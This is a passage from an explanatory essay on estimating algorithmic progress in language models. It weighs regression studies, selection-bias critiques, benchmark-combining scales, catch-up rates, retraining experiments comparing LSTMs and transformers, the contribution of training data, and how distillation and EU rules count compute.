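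Over the same nine years, training compute grew about a million-fold. If methods contributed a factor of 22,000, compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also used the Shapley method to divide the fall in predicted perplexity between compute and methods. Compute's share ranges from 60% to 95%, depending on which two models they compare. It is 81% between a 2012 network and GPT-3, but rises to 93% when the earlier model is a 2018 transformer, because compute budgets grew so fast between 2018 and GPT-3. Both figures include the effect of more training text, since training on more text takes more compute.

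### When skill and scale are correlated

The regression assumes that all models published on the same date benefit equally from better methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that under this assumption Anthropic could not have better algorithms than xAI, or xAI better ones than a university. Such differences bias the estimate if laboratories with better algorithms tend to use more or less compute than others.

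The regression can misestimate algorithmic progress because it does not account for differences in skill between laboratories. Suppose ten times as much data lowers a model's error by 20% when the method stays the same. Two laboratories publish models with the same error in the same year, one using better methods and the other ten times as much data. The regression estimates that the extra data had no effect. As datasets grow and errors fall in later years, it will attribute the whole improvement to the passage of time, which stands for better methods, and so overstate algorithmic progress. If the laboratory with better methods had been the one with more data, the regression would have attributed gains from skill to data, and understated algorithmic progress.

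Whitfill works this out for a simplified case in which only the amount of data limits the model. With ε for a laboratory's skill relative to others at the time, the true relationship is

ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε

and the regression leaves out the last term. The rate of progress is b/β. Whitfill proves that the regression underestimates it if D and ε are positively correlated and overestimates it if they are negatively correlated, except when the negative relationship is extremely strong.

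It is hard to know which case applies. A company with excellent data engineers may have both the largest dataset and the best methods. But a company whose methods are far ahead can train the leading model on a modest dataset, so it has little reason to pay for a larger one.

One piece of evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the method fixed give β ≈ 0.37, while the regression gives 0.04. If 0.37 is correct and b is unchanged, the regression overstates the rate about ninefold. That factor applies to the exponent, so a gain of 2.7 times a year would shrink to about 1.1 times, and the halving time would grow from 8.4 months to more than six years.

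Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had already suggested that the gap arises partly because about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which steep and shallow scaling laws are hard to tell apart.

Whitfill also simulated the bias with the real dates and dataset sizes from the study. When the true rate was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between skill and data produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. The exact numbers depend on how much skill varies, which Whitfill had to assume.

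Adding more models of the same kind would not remove this bias. To remove it, researchers would have to assign methods and compute themselves, or find events that changed a laboratory's compute but not its skill, perhaps a late delivery of chips. In the newsletter, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are useful for only a year or two, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. The scale can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark if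 other models and benchmarks link them, much as Elo ratings can compare chess players who have never met.

To get a rate of algorithmic progress, they related capability C to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparisons within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a training recipe, so differences in skill between laboratories can't distort k. This answers part of Whitfill's objection. The average was k = 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain in capability from compute alone would have required multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

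The result is only as reliable as k, which depends on 12 models. The rate is 4 times a year with the value of k from the Llama 2 family (0.20) and 20 times a year with the value from Llama 3.1 (0.12). A smaller k means that compute appears to achieve less, so the formula attributes more of the progress to methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Their full range for the rate is 1 to 50 times a year.

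### Catching up

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. It applies the fixed-threshold method at many levels of an index of ten benchmarks, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each level, Scher took the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average that gives more weight to levels with more data was 57-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher expected a 20-fold reduction a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

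Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show that such rates are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40-fold a year. The newer model is smaller but costs more to use because it writes much longer answers. This offsets part of the saving in training, but Scher's estimate leaves it out because it counts only training compute.

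In the 2026 newsletter, Ho's best guess is a gain of 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though Ho says the guess might change from day to day. One reason to believe the rate is at least several-fold is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses the relationship between compute and scores on that test to derive a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

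Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and arrives at a lower rate, about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli relies most on an estimate for inference, based on the prices of models that anyone can download. By that estimate, the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year.

| Source | Performance held fixed | Fall in compute per year | Range |
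|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text | 2.7× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Index of ten benchmarks | 16× (median) | 2–200× |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | General capability | 10× | 2–50× |
| Tadepalli | Mixed, mainly inference | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

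Much of the spread in the estimates arises because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. The later benchmark scores also reflect post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant and, in recent models, trains it to reason before answering. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude models known to be distilled from larger ones, while Scher includes them because developers trying to catch up can use distillation. Newer models also have an advantage on tests that developers now train for, and some were probably trained on the questions themselves.

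Agreement between estimates can be misleading for the same reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources with halving times between six and eight months: the 2024 regression, a guess of 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a study of inference prices. But the regression estimates the computing power needed for training, while the price study tracks the price of using a model, and the two could easily have fallen at different speeds.

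### Lines through two or three models

Some of Scher's individual slopes are absurd. At an index score of 45, the line implies that compute requirements fell 30,000-fold a year. At a score of 50, two models from August and September 2025 give a rate of 2.1-fold a year. When Scher also includes models whose training compute is less certain, the addition of a third model, from July, raises that rate to 2.65 × 10¹⁶.

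The cause is the short time between the models. If a model released m months later needs 1/f of the compute to match the earlier one, the annual rate is f^(12/m). Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 performed similarly to Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the training compute, so the annual rate is 5¹², or about 244 million. Outsiders have to estimate the compute of both models. If the true ratio were 2.5 instead of 5, the rate would be about 60,000, or 4,096 times lower. With two years between the models, the same twofold error would change the annual rate by a factor of 1.4.

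The estimates also depend on the first model on the line. A commenter on Scher's post argued that xAI and Meta had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods in Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, so any efficient successor would look like rapid progress. When Scher repeated the analysis without those two models, the median stayed at 16, but the weighted average fell from 57 to 44.

Choosing the model with the least compute at each level adds another bias, because a model whose compute has been underestimated is likely to be chosen. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of 200, before Scher found errors of this kind in the database. The median is less sensitive to such errors, so 16 is the more believable of the two headline figures.

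### A regression with developers in it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allow some developers to be more skilled than others. They gathered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Their regression is

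ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

where y is the score after correcting for lucky guesses and C is training compute. The term δ is the progress all developers share in a given period, ν is the advantage of a particular developer, and ε is whatever remains for the individual model. The left-hand side, the log-odds, is 0 for a score of 50% and 2.2 for a score of 90%. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%, or a score of 90% to 95%.

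The other effects can also be converted into compute. From the first period, which ended in September 2023, to the last, which began in July 2024, shared progress added 0.692, equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. By the same conversion, Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and the Chinese company DeepSeek 2.3 times. Even after removing the effects of period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a mathematics test, shared progress was equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 11, and the spread between models was a factor of 186.

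The factor of 41 reflects specialisation, errors in the compute figures and preparation for the test as well as differences in methods, because ε includes all of these. Many of the 809 models are modified versions of one another. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 entries derive from 211 base models. In the regression, some developers have clear advantages, but the estimated advantages for OpenAI and Anthropic are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

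The shared gain of 7.5 is less certain than it looks. All of it came between the first and second of the three periods. For the 122 models from ten major developers, the published coefficients imply a factor of only 2.2. When Mertens and colleagues split those models by size, the factor is 1.7 for the smaller half and 51 for the larger half. This is partly due to the problem that affected the Llama estimates. Among large models, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, so matching a given improvement takes far more compute.

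The developer terms only partly answer Whitfill's objection. Each term is constant over the whole period, so it doesn't account for a developer improving faster than the others. The terms also don't correct for the possibility that a developer systematically gives its largest budgets to its more efficient or less efficient models.

### Why compute dominates at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to training compute. They calculated this estimate by adding up the terms of their regression for the top model in a period. Compute's share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores.

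A share of a total score depends on what counts as zero, so the changes between models are easier to interpret. The table compares the change in the best model with the change in the smallest model, among those from major developers, that scores at least 15%:

| | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 70B → GPT-4.5 | Google's Flan-UL2 → Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
| Score | 30.2% → 84.6% | 16.6% → 18.0% |
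| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 → 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 → 10^21.4 |
| Change in log-odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| From shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| From the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change in log-odds | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared progress contributed the same 0.7 in both cases. At the frontier, developers used better methods and about 5,000 times the compute, and the compute contributed four times as much as the methods. In the other column, the score hardly changed while compute fell 50-fold, so better methods made up for all the missing compute. Methods can therefore improve at the same speed in both comparisons but be the main factor in only one.

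The 5,000-fold increase overstates how fast frontier compute usually grows. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the data for its period, but OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. GPT-4.5 came out 19 months after Llama 2. At the usual fivefold growth per year, frontier compute would have increased about 13-fold in that time and added 0.9 to the log-odds, little more than the 0.7 from shared progress. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate. If it is ten times too high, 0.8 of the 2.9 credited to compute belongs to the individual model instead. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that compute was the main cause at the frontier. That conclusion seems sound for the models they compared, but 80% to 90% is probably too high a share for compute at the frontier in general.

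The compute saving for the small model, Nvidia's Minitron, may also be overstated. For a model with 4 billion parameters, 10^21.4 FLOP covers training on only about 100 billion tokens, very little for a model of its time. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller version with the larger model's help. As with DistilBERT, the 50-fold saving leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. With small developers included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold.

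Catch-up gains tend to be larger than frontier gains partly because a developer who is catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs, knows the goal is achievable and may have read how others reached it. The leading developer has none of these advantages. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to keep the lead without better access to compute than its rivals, although rivals can soon match its older models with much less compute.

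Researchers can observe catching up directly, because someone eventually trains a model that matches an earlier score with less compute. Measuring how much better methods contributed to progress at the frontier requires a comparison with a model that nobody has trained. For GPT-4.5, that would be a model trained with Llama 2's methods and GPT-4.5's compute.

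## Language models: retraining old recipes

Training a model with Llama 2's methods and GPT-4.5's compute would cost far too much for a research experiment, but researchers have made the same kind of comparison on small models, using millions of times less compute. They train models with both the old and new methods themselves and choose the training text and compute budget, so differences in skill between laboratories can't distort the result as they can in a regression. But they have to extrapolate from models far too weak to be useful.

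### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and current components. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, tried several learning rates (the size of each training step) and measured how much compute each version needed to reach an average error of 5.3 per token (a perplexity of 200), the lowest error that every version could reach.

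| Newer component | Alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for updating parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, the nonlinear step in a layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
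| Newer schedule for the learning rate | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

Researchers usually assume that the gains from individual algorithmic improvements multiply. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components of a modern transformer at once, which produced a model close to the original 2017 transformer. If the individual gains multiplied, the modern version would need 3.55 times less compute than the reverted one. In the experiment, it needed 1.33 times less.

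The experiments also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the usual design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read in a fixed-size list of numbers, whereas a transformer can look back directly at every earlier token through an operation called attention. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7× advantage for the modern transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9×.

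Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than it did in the Model T, so the experiment would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, an old component may reduce performance more in a modern transformer than it did among other old components.

The size of the shortfall is less certain. The gains of 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9×. The 2.7× gain is fairly close to the predicted 3.55×.

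### LSTMs and transformers at several sizes

For the scaling experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers, 2017-style transformers and LSTMs on the same collection of web text. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design, they fitted a curve to the lowest error reached at each compute budget:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the estimated irreducible error, and a larger α means that the error falls faster as compute C grows. The last column of this table follows from α, because halving the error above 1.9 takes 2^(1/α) times the compute:

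| Design | α | Compute to halve the error above 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700× |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 2,400× |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000× |

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grows with compute, from 7.9× at an error of 5.3 to 29× at an error of 4.4. The two transformer curves are almost parallel, so the changes that separate them give a nearly constant gain. AdamW and stochastic gradient descent also produced nearly parallel curves.

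These figures count operations and leave out how fast a machine can perform them. During training, a transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once, while an LSTM processes them in order. GPUs are much better at parallel processing, so the transformer's advantage in training time was probably larger than its advantage in FLOP.

### Extending the curves to 2023

By 2023, a notable model took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to train. In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to that budget and account for a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM:

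| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and training text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |

The paper's first version gave a total of 6,930×, and secondary sources still repeat its figures. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain from published models in 2024, which is 6.5 times the paper's current total. The difference could come from better data, better tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens), many small inventions, or an error in the extrapolation.

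The rebalancing changed how developers divide compute between parameters and tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most additional compute for a larger model. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the amount of text should grow about as fast as the model, and demonstrated this with their model Chinchilla. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the older rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while the formula that Gundlach and colleagues treat as correct gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. A developer who followed the newer formula could match the older design with 3.7 times less compute. This gain also depends on scale, rising by the same formula from about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP to about 18× at 10²⁴.

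Nobody knows how many developers followed the 2020 rule, but this uncertainty affects only how the formula divides the gain between the first two rows. The training runs determine the product of those rows, about 1,300×. The 2.6× for everything else includes a 2× estimate from other studies.

The extrapolation is a bigger problem. The largest training runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves are extended by about five orders of magnitude, and the effect of a small error in either exponent grows with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it, so that conclusion is more secure than the 3,360× figure.

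The LSTM may also be weaker than it had to be. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate as carefully as the transformer's. They also removed dropout, a technique that discourages memorising the training text, and removing it lowered the error from 6.5 to 5.9 in a test at one size. But they took most other settings from a 2017 study and did not retune them at each size. They found little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs, while researchers spent years learning to scale transformers. Some of the gain credited to the transformer may come from that experience.

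The way the LSTMs were scaled up could also matter. Every LSTM in the main comparison had a single layer. The largest had 20.5 million parameters, but 19.3 million of them were in its token table, which stored 384 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens. That left about 1.2 million for the LSTM layer itself, while the largest transformer had about 16 million parameters outside its token table. A differently shaped LSTM might have a steeper curve, although the two-layer LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues tried did worse at every size.

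Some recurrent networks scale well. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), including LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, trained a redesigned LSTM at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and found that it reached a lower error than transformers with the same compute. Developers still gained just as much by replacing the old LSTM, but the result suggests that the gain came from fixing that particular design's problems and that attention was only one way to fix them.

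### Yearly growth of 63% or zero

The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. When compute grows that steadily, a single change whose benefit grows with scale can look like a long series of inventions. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts transformers trained on increasing amounts of compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the model can have more parameters without doing more computation per token. A dense transformer, the ordinary kind, uses all its parameters for every token.

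The compute-equivalent gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2× when measured against dense transformers. All the growth relative to LSTMs comes from larger compute budgets, which widen the gap between the transformer's curve and the LSTM's.

The growth rate of zero depends on treating the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant 2×, which may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this gain also increases with compute. The gain is 7× at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. If either is right, the same models also improve relative to dense transformers as compute grows, without any new invention.

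Methods improved much less for anyone training with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. By comparison, hardware that doubled in computing power every two years would have improved 32-fold in a decade.

### An earlier test at two sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already looked for scale dependence by testing the same changes on two small versions of GPT-2. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps a modified model needed to reach the final error of the unmodified one:

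| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention, which moves less data in memory | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| These three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention, which stores less in memory | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention, which skips some earlier tokens | 0.52× | 0.96× |

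Sanderson and colleagues call the first three changes compute-independent because they help at both model sizes. They call the two new forms of attention compute-dependent because these slowed learning in the smaller model but hardly affected the larger one. The table gives little support for the first label, because the combined gain from the three changes also depended on scale, falling by almost half when the model's size roughly doubled.

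The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Both new forms of attention ended with a lower error than the unmodified model, which by the study's definition means a gain of at least 1, but the reported gains are below 1. Even without this inconsistency, two model sizes this close together would be weak evidence of a trend.

The separate gains from the three helpful changes multiply to 3.65× in the smaller model and 1.92× in the larger one, close to the 3.48× and 1.80× measured when the changes were combined. The large shortfall in the other study may therefore be specific to the components that Gundlach and colleagues reverted.

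FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, a 1.5× speedup. The table does not show this gain because the number of steps stayed the same. Like Pixar's rewritten renderer, FlashAttention reduces the time the machine spends waiting for data.

For the transformer itself, Sanderson and colleagues rely on translation results from 2017. The basic transformer matched or beat the best earlier system with 23 times less compute, and a larger one performed about as well as a system that had used 52 times as much. Both figures overstate the transformer's advantage because the earlier systems combined several networks, which takes a lot of compute for a small gain in accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues' curves show a 77× gain at 2017 compute budgets.

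*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025), written by one of the researchers, attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent changes. That figure seems to come from comparing multiplied factors. On a logarithmic scale, the share is about 86% using the study's lowest estimate for each change, close to the 88% for the first two rows of Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown. The two shares are similar partly because, in both calculations, most of the gain comes from the transformer.

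### Seven recipes and seven data sets

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) varied the training text, which Gundlach's and Sanderson's teams kept fixed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public data set, then trained models on combinations of the two with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest data set, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from a much larger collection of web pages, filtered to keep the text most likely to improve a model.

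Prediction errors can't be compared across data sets, because some text is easier to predict. Patel and Han therefore scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data had a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× over the oldest, and the newest recipe had a gain of 3.7×. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 66% of the two gains combined.

This result depends on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a data set released between those years, includes medical papers, computer code, patents and court opinions. Models trained on it did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with simple questions in everyday English. They might do better on programming tests.

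The experiment also doesn't capture much of what model research was meant to achieve. Patel and Han argue that this research mainly made larger budgets usable, because training a big model can fail when the numbers inside it grow out of control or the machines run out of memory. At a budget where the old recipe fails, its replacement has no finite compute-equivalent gain. Training runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP are too small for most of these failures to occur.

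Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering improved results at small training budgets but worsened them at large ones.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of data still matters for larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports runs by Nvidia with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, or about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The average score on ten tasks was 60.1 with one filtered data set, 57.0 with a second and 53.2 with a third. This spread of seven points was larger than the gain from the architecture change that the paper tests, so the paper uses the same data for all 64 of its models. But all three data sets are recent, so the spread doesn't show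 how much data has improved since 2019.

### Why adding scores differs from multiplying compute

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent. If so, combining the newest data with the newest recipe should give a gain of about 44× (12.0 × 3.7). But when they measured the combination directly, they found a gain of 1.57× a year, or 15× over six years. The error range for the yearly rate, 1.49 to 1.65, gives 11× to 20× over the same period, so measurement noise is unlikely to explain the gap.

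Their evidence for independence concerns benchmark scores at a single budget, 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They trained all 49 combinations and fitted the formula

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the data

which explained 88% of the variation in scores. The remaining 12% is larger than it sounds. It corresponds to a typical deviation of √0.12, or about a third of the spread of the scores. Patel and Han trained each combination only once for this test, so they can't tell whether the deviations come from interaction or chance. A formula with this many adjustable effects would also explain about a quarter of the variation in purely random scores.

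Even if the scores added up exactly, the compute gains might not multiply, because the size of each gain depends on how fast scores fall as the compute budget shrinks.

Suppose better data adds 6 points at every compute budget and a better recipe adds 3. Suppose also that cutting the budget from 10¹⁹ to 10¹⁸ FLOP lowers the score by 6 points, that cutting it from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁷ lowers it by another 12, and that within each range the score falls linearly with the logarithm of the budget. Starting from 10¹⁹ FLOP, the better data offsets a full tenfold cut, a gain of 10×. The recipe offsets half of that cut on the logarithmic scale, a gain of √10, or 3.2×. Together they add 9 points, of which 6 offset the first tenfold cut and 3 offset a quarter of the next. The combined gain is 10^1.25, or 18×, although multiplying the separate gains gives 32×.

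If every tenfold cut in compute lowered scores by the same amount, for every recipe and data set, then improvements that add in score would multiply when measured as compute gains. If scores fell more slowly at small compute budgets, as can happen when a weak model is already close to guessing, the combined gain would be larger than the product of the separate gains. Testing whether the gains are independent in compute would therefore require a full curve of score against compute for each combination, instead of a single score.

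The direct measurement of 15× is the better estimate of total progress because it compares the complete old method with the complete new one. If the separate gains were measured with the other ingredient at its 2019 level, the new recipe adds only about 1.25× once the data is new, and the new data adds only about 4× once the recipe is new. Averaging over both orders of adding the two, as the Shapley method does, gives 7.0× for data and 2.2× for recipes. Data then accounts for 72% of the total gain in logarithmic terms, so Patel and Han's main conclusion holds at this scale and on these benchmarks.

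### What counts as an algorithm

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho says the best argument for the importance of data comes from the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often artificial text aimed at the tasks they want models to perform. They spend billions of dollars on this data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Calling everything except compute "algorithmic" mislabels this work. Ho also observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, but a scale-dependent method can't, because its gain doesn't change when the compute budget stays the same.

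The researcher Steve Byrnes divides "algorithmic progress" further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Changes to the learning method, such as new architectures, have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, not counting the transformer. Byrnes treats techniques for handling longer texts separately because their value is hard to express in compute. Tuning software for particular hardware can save a lot, but only up to a limit, since a chip can't be more than 100% busy. Another category is data, including training on the outputs of other models. Finally, some changes let a model do new things, such as follow instructions or understand images, and a single efficiency figure does not describe them well.

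Lumping these together can lead to counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity for useful arithmetic. It buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and the share falls to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company may record a 1.5× gain from better software, but an outsider sees more chips running at the usual 60% and counts the whole increase as compute. Multiplying the two figures counts the engineers' work twice. Byrnes suspects that this inflates Dario Amodei's estimate of a fourfold gain a year, but admits having no experience training language models.

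As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a factor of roughly 600. Byrnes proposes splitting this into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the learning method, 2.5× from tuning and 8× from data. Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600, and other combinations would also fit. Using nanochat's recipe to train a model on GPT-2's data would directly test the 8× for data.

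In the discussion under the post, one commenter lists about a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, including an optimiser called Muon that may give another 2× gain. A member of Gundlach's team replies that the study stops in mid-2023, before these techniques appeared. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach examines such newer techniques through a public contest to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible, and attributes the largest part of the speed-up to changes in architecture. Because contestants all train on the same text, the contest can't measure the contribution of better data.

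Another commenter rejects the distinction between data and algorithms. AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself, and most people would credit those games to its method. The same could apply to a language model trained on text that another program wrote. Training problems with checkable answers were also of little use until researchers found a way to train models on them, so it makes little sense to ask whether the problems or the method contributed more.

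### The teacher's compute

Distillation is the clearest example of how a gain credited to better data can depend on uncounted compute. In ordinary training, a language model learns from the one token that came next in the text. In distillation, a larger model, the teacher, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the smaller student learns to match those probabilities. This gives the student more information per token, but training the teacher and running it on the student's training text takes extra compute.

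Take an invented case in which a student with 4 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens. Its teacher has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Suppose that an ordinary model of the student's size would need 2.4 × 10²² FLOP to become as good. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, and running a model takes about two:

| Compute counted | FLOP | Compute-equivalent gain |
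|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 10× |
| Also running the teacher on the student's text | 1.6 × 10²² | 1.5× |
| Also a tenth of the teacher's training | 7.5 × 10²² | 0.3× |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 6.0 × 10²³ | 0.04× |

Running the teacher, without counting its training, takes almost six times as much compute as training the student. A developer who has already stored the teacher's outputs can leave the compute for running it out of the student's total, and one who plans to train ten students can count a tenth of the teacher's training compute toward each.

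Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested when distillation is worth the compute it takes, including any used to train the teacher. Their teachers and students had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is the better use of compute. If the teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation is better, but only up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. Given enough data or compute, ordinary training reaches an equally low error. A better teacher can also make the student worse, because beyond some point the student can no longer imitate it well.

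Distillation may also explain much of the fall in the price of using language models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score and estimates that methods improve about threefold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Byrnes attributes most of this to small models learning from ever better large ones. A commenter objected that distillation should give a single jump, after which small models can only improve as fast as their teachers. Byrnes replied that improving at that rate is enough to keep lowering the price. If a 40-billion-parameter student of this year's teacher gets the same score as a 100-billion-parameter student of last year's teacher, the price of that score has fallen, and much of the compute behind the fall went into the newer teacher.

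Regulators have had to decide which compute to count. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on its AI Act count the original model's compute toward a distilled version's total. Developers must also count the compute they use to generate artificial training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Researchers could apply the same rules when they estimate algorithmic progress, but they would have to know which other models each model learned from. Ho, for example, can only guess whether OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

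## Reasoning models and unfamiliar games: scores at a stated cost

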